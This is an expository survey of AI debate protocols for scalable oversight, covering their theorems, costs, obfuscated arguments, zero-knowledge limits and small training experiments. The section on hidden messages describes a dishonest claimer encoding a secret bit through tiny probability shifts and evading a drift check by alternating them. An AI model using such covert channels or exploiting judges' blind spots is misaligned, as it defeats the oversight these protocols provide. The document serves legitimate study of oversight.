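The answer to many questions depends on whom you ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by drawing a person at random for each question, so the oracle's answer is random. Suppose three quarters of people would say that a certain caffeine study has a clear flaw. A record with "no flaw" at that step is less likely but not wrong. A dishonest claimer could pick a convenient answer at every step and reach a conclusion that an honest run would almost never produce. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open in 2018.

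The randomised protocol solves it by having the claimer report probabilities and then letting chance choose the answers. Each step goes as follows:

1. The claimer reports the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the entries so far. For the caffeine study it reports 0.75.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can depend on the other. The debaters add them and drop the whole part: 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43 becomes 0.43.
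3. If the result is at most the reported probability, the entry is "yes", and otherwise it is "no". Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the record now says that the study has a flaw.
4. The questioner can stop the debate here and object to the reported probability. If it doesn't, the debate moves on to the next step.

If the questioner objects, the judge asks many people that one question and compares the share of "yes" answers with the reported probability. The claimer loses if the two differ by more than a set tolerance and wins otherwise, so a baseless objection almost always fails. If the questioner doesn't object, the last entry is the verdict.

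If at least one debater chooses its number at random, the sum is random whatever the other one does. So the claimer can't control the answers, but it can still misstate every probability by slightly less than the tolerance. Whether these small errors add up depends on the program.

### The Lipschitz condition

A program is K-Lipschitz if small errors in the probabilities of human answers grow by less than a factor of K on the way to the verdict. In symbols, for the true oracle O and any other oracle O′,

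|P(verdict is yes with O) − P(verdict is yes with O′)| < K · max |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|,

where the maximum is over all questions z.

Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 people at random and returns that person's answer. If every answer becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to be "yes", so does the verdict, and K is about 1. Now suppose the program reports whether an odd number of the 1,000 people say "yes". If everyone's answer was certain and each now has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the verdict flips with probability

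(1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 43%.

For still smaller errors, K approaches 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the condition is a mild restriction, because a result that a tiny error in one answer can overturn is hardly meaningful. But it also excludes some ordinary tasks. A contract might be sound only if all of its 1,000 clauses are sound. If people are sure that every clause is sound, and each judgment is then given a 0.1% chance of error, the contract fails 63% of the time. Here too K approaches 1,000. Drafting a contract is the paper's opening example, and the randomised theorem covers it only with a very large amount of work, unless the program asks about the clauses in a way that tolerates more error.

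Given the condition, the proof treats a slightly dishonest debate as an honest run with slightly different people. The protocol sets d = 150K, and an honest questioner will almost certainly object to any report that is further than 1/d from the truth. If all reports are closer than that, the verdict's probability shifts by less than K/d, or 1/150. An honest run of the program accepts a true claim at least two times in three. After that shift and some allowance for sampling errors, the claimer still wins with probability at least

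(2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)² ≈ 0.63.

The theorem rounds this down to 3/5 and limits the chance that a false claim is accepted to 2/5. The judge asks on the order of K² questions, and the honest side does on the order of K²T log T work.

### What "independent of the length" costs

The number of questions doesn't depend on T, but it is large even for the most error-tolerant programs. The table uses the original protocol's constants, and its figure for the honest debater assumes a program of a million steps.

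| Quantity | Formula | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error the judge tolerates | 1/(4d) | 1/600 | 1/6,000 |
| Human answers for the one disputed step | 192 d² ln 100 | 19.9 million | 1.99 billion |
| Predicted human answers the honest debater draws at each step | 192 d² ln(100T) | 80 million | 8 billion |

People could run the program themselves with at most T judgments, so even at K = 1 the debate saves human effort only if the program needs more than about 20 million judgments. The right side also wins a single debate only 60% of the time. To be right 99% of the time, the judge would need the majority verdict of about 130 debates, which could take up to 2.6 billion human answers.

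The constants keep the proof simple but are not the best possible. Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers per dispute. The number is still so large because halving a poll's error takes four times as many people. In practice, a model trained on human answers would probably have to supply the samples, and the guarantee would then be about agreement with that model. An honest debater could avoid sampling by stating the probability directly, but at K = 1 the stated probability would have to be within 1/1,200 of the true value.

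Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the randomised theorem in the Lean proof language. It has different constants and draws its random numbers from outside the debate. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version's constants.

The theorem shows that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the argument, which nobody had proved for noisy judgments. It doesn't give a procedure that would be practical for a laboratory to run with human raters. The version with fixed answers is much closer to practical, since it needs only one human label per debate.

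### Writing the work out in steps people can judge

Both theorems measure the honest side's work against a version of the task in which a person could judge every step, but a model may have a much shorter method. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, discusses this gap. If any computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, a version that people can judge always exists and is at most polynomially longer, though a polynomial can still be large. During training, a model may learn a quick rule of thumb whose full justification is about as long as the model's training data. An honest debater that has to write out that justification can't win in practice.

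An obvious remedy is to expand only the disputed part. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full version has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the claimer writes its own 1,000 steps, the questioner picks one, and the claimer expands only that one, so the claimer writes 2,000 steps in all.

This fails against an obfuscated argument, in which one of the 1,000 answers is false and neither side knows which. The questioner then has to expand all of them, which eliminates the saving. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting the questioner give the claimer a related problem in which the questioner has planted a solution, to test whether anyone can solve problems of that kind. They found that this works in some examples and fails in others.

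Irving points out that the theory of debate assumes a checking procedure that would give a safe answer if people could run it in full. Random answers can represent disagreement between people, but not a mistake that most of them share. If nine raters in ten overlook a flaw, the protocol treats 10% as the true probability that the study is flawed and penalises a claimer who reports a higher one. At a 2024 machine learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed problems for future work, including debaters who exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

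### Proofs that survive a black box

A theorem "relativises" if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever it contains. The result that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises almost by definition, because the players take turns choosing values for the variables and only the judge's final evaluation uses the box. The proof that a single claimer can do the same (IP = PSPACE) does not relativise, because the judge needs the box's values at points such as (5,7), where the box is undefined.

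Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is best read as a rule of thumb for cases where people are the judges. When a program can do the judging, methods that use the program's code are also available.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless do without a second debater in two cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, the claimer must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, which a modest number of random checks will detect, as with the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano described.

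Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a claimer could change its account after seeing which entries the judge wants to check. Chen and colleagues have the claimer send a checksum of each batch of questions and answers at the start, which limits how much it can change them later. The number of questions to the oracle is then roughly proportional to 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of batches. Another version removes that factor but is secure only against claimers with limited computing power.

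In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and one question to it is enough. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for a person.

Robustness is a demanding requirement. The contract with 1,000 clauses fails it, because one bad clause changes the verdict. A debate with fixed human answers handles that contract easily, provided that the questioner is honest and competent. So we must either trust that one of the two debaters is honest and competent, or restructure the task so that no small group of answers can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest restructuring the task by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

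### Counting the bits that the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how much of the debate the judge has to read, whereas doubly-efficient debate counts questions to people. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debaters' messages together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The judge can choose which bit to read next based on those it has already read.

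They describe a problem by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If the claimer says the output is 1, the two sides can work back from the output toward the inputs by Lorenzen's rules, with the claimer choosing at "or" gates and the questioner at "and" gates. The bound is the circuit's depth plus one, as in the example with 1,024 subclaims.

For a deep circuit, the single-step challenge is better. The claimer writes down the value of every gate, and the questioner gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, that number has 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

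| Circuit | Bits read when walking back | Bits read in a single-step challenge | Bits the claimer writes in a single-step challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 gates, depth 10 | 11 | 13 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,576 gates, depth 1,024 | 1,025 | 23 | 1,048,576 |

The same method can replace the judge's own computation. If a debate ends with the judge running a long program on the whole transcript, the claimer can write out every step of that program too, and the questioner can point to an error. The judge then checks one gate instead of running the program. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate whose judge runs in polynomial time, so for an input of n bits, the judge's program becomes a circuit of at most nᶜ gates, where c is a constant. The judge reads c log n + 3 bits.

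The converse also holds. A judge who reads only a·log n bits, for some constant a, can reach at most nᵃ different positions in all possible debates, so the debaters can shorten their messages to polynomial length. Together, the two results show that reading on the order of log n bits is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the machine a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

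The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read each one in at least one possible debate. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two next positions, so a judge with ℓ reads can reach at most 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. So ℓ must be at least log n, which is 20 for about a million bits. A judge that tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 reads.

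It would be hard to prove that some practical problem needs many more. A lower bound of log n + 6 for a problem in NP would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates, and the best circuit lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a problem in NP is about 5n.

For an input of a million bits, the bound on how many bits the judge must read depends on the size of the judge's circuit. It is around 20 if the circuit is about as large as the input, but 63 if the circuit has n³ gates, so they are too generous in concluding that around 20 reads are enough regardless of how complex the problem is. Reading 63 bits is still very little, but the claimer would have to write down 10¹⁸ gate values.

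The debaters in this theory also have unlimited computing power. For a given circuit, the honest side only has to evaluate the gates, much as in doubly-efficient debate, but for a general problem in PSPACE it must first play the underlying game perfectly, which may take an exponentially long search.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of a person's time. The value of one gate in a circuit of a million gates means nothing to a human reader, and a single bit may record a judgment that takes an hour. The judge in this theory is a known program, and the debaters need its code to write out its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a person or a language model, or when the debaters' computing power is limited. The result is therefore best read as showing how little a judge must look at once the debaters have done everything else.

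### An honest winner with a second message

A protocol can produce the right verdict and still let the claimer choose among many winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The claimer can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

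They measure this freedom in the randomised protocol. A claimer that wants to convey a hidden bit raises every reported probability by Δ if the bit is 1 and lowers it by Δ if the bit is 0. If Δ is below 1/(16d), this hardly changes its chance of winning. When an honest run would accept the claim two times in three, the claimer still wins between 65% and 68% of the time. But the transcript's information about the hidden bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the bit is revealed.

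At K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400. Suppose the debate has 5.76 million steps, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The shift adds or removes about 2,400 "yes" entries, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 1,200. Someone who knew the true probabilities could infer the hidden bit correctly from the total about 98% of the time, even though no single report was far enough off to justify an objection.

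To address this, Holland and colleagues also let the questioner object to a steady drift over the last W steps. This catches shifts of about 1/(d√W), which is 1/15,000 with K = 1 and a window of 10,000 steps. The judge must then estimate the true probability at every step in the window instead of at one, so a window as long as the debate would cancel the saving that debate is meant to provide. A claimer could also evade the check by shifting odd steps up and even steps down, which leaves the average unchanged but is just as easy to read for anyone who knows the pattern. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential.

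The theorem is about shifts in reported probabilities, though the paper's motivation is the framing and order of true statements. The same problem is probably worse in ordinary language, where a debater has far more choices than one who reports numbers. But the theorem shows only that the information is present, not that a judge would notice it or be influenced by it.

### Evidence that the judge must not see

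Sometimes the claimer has a good reason to hide its evidence. An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records that a physician would have to assess. A company may want to convince a partner that a new molecule passes laboratory tests without revealing its structure. For ordinary computations, cryptographers have zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a judge that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that this is not possible in general when the claim depends on an oracle such as a physician or a laboratory, even if the judge may work for much longer than the original computation takes.

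Their proof uses a table of random zeros and ones with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the identity of that row is secret. To look up an entry, the judge has to name the row, just as a laboratory needs to have a molecule to test it.

A protocol cannot prove the claim and also keep the row secret. If it could, a cheating claimer could pick a row at random, pretend that all its entries are zero, and send whatever an honest claimer would send if that were true. About 37% of such tables have no row of zeros, and then the judge must reject. But if the chosen row really were all zeros, the judge would receive the same messages and would have to accept. The two tables differ only in that row, so the judge can tell them apart only by looking there, which means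 it must have learned which row it is.

Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only the claimer knows it, the honest questioner and the judge can be treated as a single judge facing one claimer, so the same proof applies. This argument covers debates whose honest questioner works in polynomial time, as in doubly-efficient debate, but not those that need a more powerful questioner. The result is also about a table with no pattern, which is the hardest case. Real laboratory results have regularities, so a private check may still be possible for a particular task.

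Chiesa and colleagues got around the problem by changing the oracle. If the physician or laboratory cryptographically signs every answer, the claimer can keep the signed answers to itself and give an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it has them, that the signatures are valid and that the computation accepts. The judge never has to ask the oracle about the evidence. This also removes the need for an honest questioner, though everyone must trust the signer.

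Chiesa and colleagues also present signing as an alternative to debate for scalable oversight. But the signer has to answer every query in the computation. In a doubly-efficient debate, the debaters predict those answers, and people answer questions only about the disputed step. Signing therefore suits a database or an automated laboratory better than a busy physician.

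## Protocols for arguments that survive small errors: prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity challenge

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by having the claimer write out the whole argument. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting every piece of code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Splitting the claim and expanding one part at a time would take much less work, but then the questioner may again know that an argument is wrong without knowing which part to attack. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that still splits the claim but doesn't require the questioner to find the flaw. However, a true claim is sure to win only if its argument survives small errors in its parts. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same arguments with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee.

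### A questioner who gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate the claimer is the prover and the questioner is the estimator. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, a debate goes like this:

1. The claimer states an answer, and the questioner gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The claimer says whether the questioner's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
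3. The questioner gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so it can express that two of them would probably fail together.
4. A program draws one combination from those probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. If the result differs from the questioner's earlier probability in the direction the claimer predicted, the questioner pays the claimer in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the claimer pays.
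5. The claimer chooses one subclaim, and the game returns to step 2. When a subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

So the claimer, not the questioner, chooses where to look. It gets a small opening reward if an answer drawn from the questioner's first probability matches its own, and after that it earns rewards only by showing that the questioner's probabilities are wrong. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last.

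Suppose the claim is that more than half of 12 studies show a drug works, and eight do. The judge can check a single study, so one split is enough. With ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1/16, the stake on consistency is 1/4, and the stake on the judge's answer is 1. The table shows what an honest claimer earns on average if the questioner tells the truth, and if it pretends the main claim has only a 20% chance of being true.

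| Questioner's numbers | Opening reward | Consistency | Judge's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% for the claim, then the truth about each study | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% for the claim, then 80% for each of the eight studies | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2125 |

In the last row, the questioner tries to make its lie consistent by claiming an 80% chance that two of the eight studies, chosen at random, are both wrong, which would eliminate the majority. Each study then has a 20% chance of being wrong. These probabilities are consistent, but the claimer can pick any of the eight studies and the judge will find that it is right. The questioner has to give up its lie at some point, and because the stakes grow, it loses more there than it saved on the opening reward.

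### Why the questioner need not find the flaw

Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its parts are true, but one part is false and neither side can tell which. In the older protocols, the questioner had to pick a part and would pick the wrong one 99 times in 100. In prover-estimator debate, it can say that the main claim is false and that each part has a 1% chance of being the false one.

The claimer has to contest one of these numbers. If it says that 99% is too low for some part, it gains 0.01 when the part is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when the part is false, so on average it gains nothing. The questioner's ignorance does no harm because the claimer is equally ignorant, and the questioner's estimate accurately reflects what they both know.

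Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar is possible against any claimer. They start with a questioner that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If the claimer's behaviour can be used to tell these probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities and try again. A standard result about gradient descent limits how many adjustments are needed before the claimer can no longer tell the difference on average. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good questioner of limited size exists, but training still has to find one.

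The argument depends on the two sides knowing the same things. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the claimer knows where the flaw is and the questioner doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that a much stronger claimer could steer the debate in ways the questioner couldn't defend against. This is a serious restriction for a developer who wants to use an older, trusted model to question a newer one.

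### Stability

The questioner can give the same answer when all 100 parts are true, saying that the main claim is false and that each part has a 1% chance of being the false one. The claimer can then pick any part and win 0.01 for certain. But with the stakes from the drug example, it would have won 0.0625 against an honest questioner. The questioner is therefore better off denying a true claim, and an honest claimer gains little more than one with an obfuscated argument.

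Stability rules out arguments like this one. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that turns them into a verdict on the main claim. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of drawing answers z′ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ · ε.

In the drug example, two of the eight favourable studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the verdict is wrong at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. For the claim with 100 parts, ρ is 100.

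The 4% is the worst case, in which the errors always come in pairs. If the errors were independent, at least two of the eight studies would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. This difference caused a mistake in the original paper. Its definition limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, which keeps errors from clustering. The main theorem requires a limit on each subclaim's overall probability, which allows clusters. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the paper as authors.

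### What the theorems guarantee

If the claimer has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth, whatever the questioner does. Against a good questioner, a claimer that answers only a fraction of the questions correctly earns at most that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. This upper limit holds even if the argument is unstable. An honest claimer can lose its reward if its argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

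The two results show that in any Stackelberg equilibrium in which the claimer moves first, the claimer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This is an average over questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The guarantee also requires the claimer to have stable arguments that it fully understands on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the claimer is right more than 95% of the time if it lacks such arguments for at most one question in about 410,000.

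A developer could check a trained claimer's average payoff to see whether training had worked, but the payoff for honesty is small. In the same example it is 1/4,096, while the last round alone has a stake of 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is still far larger than the payoff of about 1/qᵈ that honesty would get if the questioner chose subclaims at random.

They also say that the questioner needs computing effort comparable to the claimer's, which is true only when q is a small constant. The bound on the questioner's size contains the factor q·2^(3q), because the questioner gives a probability for every combination of answers. For 12 studies this factor is about 800 billion, before multiplying by the factors for depth and accuracy. This is an upper limit from a proof, so a trained model might need far less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

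### Barnes's objection

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes, whose physics debates had exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics. But Barnes did not think the result should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed. The 2026 version is still titled *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

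Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch with Buhl, asked why people shouldn't update their views. He suggested that most people who worried about obfuscated arguments had not realised that only completeness was at stake. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem. The original post asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, and Barnes does not think the new protocol does this for the post's examples.

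The honest arguments in those examples were mostly chains in which every step mattered, and the protocol does not cover long chains of this kind, so Barnes's objection seems right about the original problem. But unlike a judge who rejects all suspicious arguments, the protocol provides a precise condition under which an honest claimer can still win without either side searching the whole argument.

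Barnes sees two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The physics debaters, for instance, might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to say which part would contain a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians often have this ability and can quickly tell that a proposed lemma is wrong, although nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor of a large number.

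Irving and Barnes also agreed that experiments since 2020 had set too low a bar. Irving said they lacked the power to detect obfuscation. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained human judges study each debate closely and must reach the right answer very reliably to experiments with large numbers of shallow debates that beat a baseline by a significant margin.

### An attempt to train small models

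Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a version of the game. Both roles started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with three and eight billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models acted as the judge. Following the theory, the questioner learned after every batch of debates and the claimer only after every fifth, so that the questioner could adapt to a nearly fixed opponent.

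Neither the questioner nor the claimer learned much. With the smallest model, the questioner's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60%, and the claimer's average reward was mostly negative while its behaviour hardly changed. With the larger models, the claimer's average reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, the next had little to do with the first, and the questioner gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

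Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory do not reliably produce good behaviour in training, and say that the failure is more than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because they list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and a model that cannot split a claim sensibly cannot respond to the incentives. The training also departed from the protocol. It used the judge model to label subclaims throughout the debate, and rewarded the questioner for matching those labels instead of following the protocol's reward rules.

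Guan and Hou also built no arguments with hidden flaws, so we can learn little about obfuscation from their results. The results do show that a working version needs models with basic skills at splitting claims and estimating probabilities. They recommend first teaching the questioner to give accurate probabilities on a curated set of subclaims, before the two models compete. Their runs were modest, but 120 training steps with the largest model still took four days.

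### Challenging an argument for being too sensitive

The protocol of Li and colleagues drops the probabilities and the payments between rounds. The claimer splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If these answers don't imply the answer it gave for the current claim, it loses at once. The questioner can then either win immediately by showing that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or choose one subclaim to pursue. After d rounds, the judge decides a single small question, and the claimer wins if its answer was right.

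To measure sensitivity, call a group of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the claimer's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest possible total weight,

maximise Σ w_B, where for each subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

In the drug example, any two of the eight favourable studies form a sensitive block, because changing both leaves six out of 12, which is not more than half. There are 28 such pairs, and each favourable study belongs to seven of them. If every pair has a weight of 1/7, the weights of the pairs containing a given favourable study add up to 1, which is within the limit, and the weights of all 28 pairs add up to 4.

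Every linear program of this kind has a twin, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here puts a weight tᵢ of at least zero on each subclaim:

minimise Σ tᵢ, where the weights of the subclaims in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1/2 on each of the eight favourable studies, and 0 on the other four, meets this condition and again adds up to 4. The two totals agree, so neither can be improved and ρ is 4. This equals the stability constant from the older protocol, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the two are always equal.

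The questioner picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σtⱼ, in proportion to its dual weight. Here, that means picking one of the eight favourable studies at random. If the claimer's main claim is false, at least two of those eight answers must also be false, so the questioner picks a false one with probability at least 1/4. The same reasoning works for any rule. When the main answer is wrong, the wrong answers to the subclaims form a sensitive block. The block's weight is at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so a random pick falls in it with probability at least 1/ρ.

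For comparison, suppose the claimer says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim. One false answer among the 50 would overturn the majority, so each is a sensitive block by itself and ρ is 50. A questioner who doesn't know which paper is wrong would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the rules cap ρ at 4, the questioner wins by pointing out that ρ is over the limit, even if the claimer counted correctly.

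The questioner doesn't need to know whether a study is sound, only the claimer's answers and the rule that combines them. In general it must consider up to 2^q blocks, but for a majority vote the symmetry between papers gives the solution immediately. A questioner that knows where the flaw is can go straight to it. This doesn't harm an honest claimer, whose answers are all correct.

This makes honest play a dominant strategy for both sides and gives a guarantee for each question. It also means the questioner's part of the guarantee needs no intelligence, because the judge could solve the linear program on a computer and draw the subclaims at random. A second AI model is therefore useful here only if it can do better than chance.

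### The price of depth

If the main claim is false, the questioner follows a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each split, so one run of d splits catches the lie with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is at least 1 in 1,024. Catching lies almost every time takes on the order of ρᵈ log n runs, where n is the length of the question in bits. About 4,700 runs are enough for a 99% chance, and each run ends in one human judgment. By comparison, if every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion.

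The saving depends on how clear the majorities are. The table applies the same rule to 99 papers at each of five levels.

| Papers counted as supporting the claim | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 882 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | about 64,700 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |

Barnes had observed that stability trades off against compactness, and the formula quantifies this tradeoff. For example, two splits with ρ = 32 need as many runs as five splits with ρ = 4.

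Repeated runs also require a very consistent judge. The proof assumes that an honest claimer never loses, so a single loss rejects the claim. If a human judge misjudges one small question in a thousand, an honest claimer would win all 4,700 runs less than 1% of the time. Asking three people and taking the majority answer would correct most of these mistakes, but only if the three err independently.

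### Why no black-box protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that ρᵈ is close to the best possible. They merge the honest questioner and the judge into a single checker, show it the entire tree, and let it talk to the claimer without limit. It may ask the human-judgment oracle m questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker's probability of accepting differs by at most m/ρᵈ between a true claim and some false one. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the checker has to ask at least 1,004 questions to be wrong at most 1% of the time.

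The proof starts with a set of human answers that makes the claim true. Because ρᵈ is large, some group of leaves would overturn the verdict if their answers changed, but the checker asks about any of them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. The proof changes only those answers and keeps the claimer's behavior the same. Until the checker asks about one of the changed leaves, it sees the same messages and answers in both cases, so it can't tell that the claim is now false.

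This result depends on two conditions. The leaves must all pose different questions, since a tree that asks one question a thousand times needs only one answer. Human judgment must also be a black box, meaning that nobody can infer an answer without asking for it. Real human judgments have patterns, and a model that has learned them may recognise which of 50 papers looks doubtful without examining all 50. The theorem does not cover what such a model can achieve.

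The bound also counts the questioner's queries together with the judge's, so it limits their combined work, not the number of human labels. A doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer even here, but its debaters must work through all 9.5 billion leaves. If a questioner could predict human answers with little compute, it could do most of the search itself and ask a person only once.

Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption or making better use of the second debater, which can solve the same problems as the first.

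### One claimer and a robust computation

If chance can choose the subclaims, a single claimer may be enough, as in the protocols of Chen and colleagues for robust computations, whose verdict survives a fraction ε of wrong human answers. The version that is secure only against claimers with limited computing power works in three steps:

1. The claimer runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the judge a hash that commits it to this record.
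2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the program accepts when it uses the recorded answers. This step involves no human judgment, so ordinary proof methods work.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The claimer reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to people.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the random checks catch none of them is at most 13.5%. If fewer are false, the verdict is right anyway. When ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, however long the record is. After allowing for the cryptography, the theorem limits the chance of accepting a false claim to one half, and repetition lowers it further.

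The two approaches are closely related. In the drug example, two wrong answers out of 12 overturn the verdict, so if the verdict is wrong, a uniform check finds a false answer at least one time in six. Li and colleagues give no weight to the four unfavourable studies, which raises this to one in four. Both approaches need more checks as the tree gets deeper. In the tree with 66 supporting papers out of 99 at each level, changing about one leaf in 6,700 can overturn the main verdict, so a uniform check would need several thousand human answers. The table gives 882 as the scale for weighted checks.

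The two protocols differ more in what the claimer has to do. The protocol of Chen and colleagues needs a description of the whole computation before it starts, and the claimer has to carry out all of it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the claimer chooses how to split claims as it goes and never expands the parts that nobody asks about, though it must know whether each subclaim is true. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the judge has no description of how to do the task, which is the usual situation when a model is more capable than its supervisors. They have not yet tested which realistic tasks are robust, or how much computation their proofs would take in practice.

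### Which arguments are stable

Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence can be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments as examples. For code review, they suggest that the claimer supply many tests, so that the case for the program does not depend on any single test.

Long proofs fail the test because every step has to be right. If the claimer keeps halving a proof, ρ is only 2 at each split, but the number of runs still grows as large as the number of steps, and splitting the proof differently doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a good alternative for mathematics, in which debaters write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a program to check and debate only the rest.

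That doesn't help with a contract whose 1,000 clauses must all be sound, since each clause requires human judgment. Here ρ is 1,000. Asking 99 people about each clause and using the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest for making tasks robust, protects against chance mistakes by individual people, but it raises ρ from 1,000 to 1,980. A dishonest claimer needs to falsify only the 50 answers that decide one clause, and a random check of one of the 99,000 answers finds a false one with probability 50/99,000, or 1/1,980.

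The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate seemed to offer a way around this. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that any claim with enough independent evidence has a stable argument, built by taking majority votes at every level. The proof relied on the original definition of stability, in which errors could not cluster. The corrected paper leaves open which problems have stable arguments.

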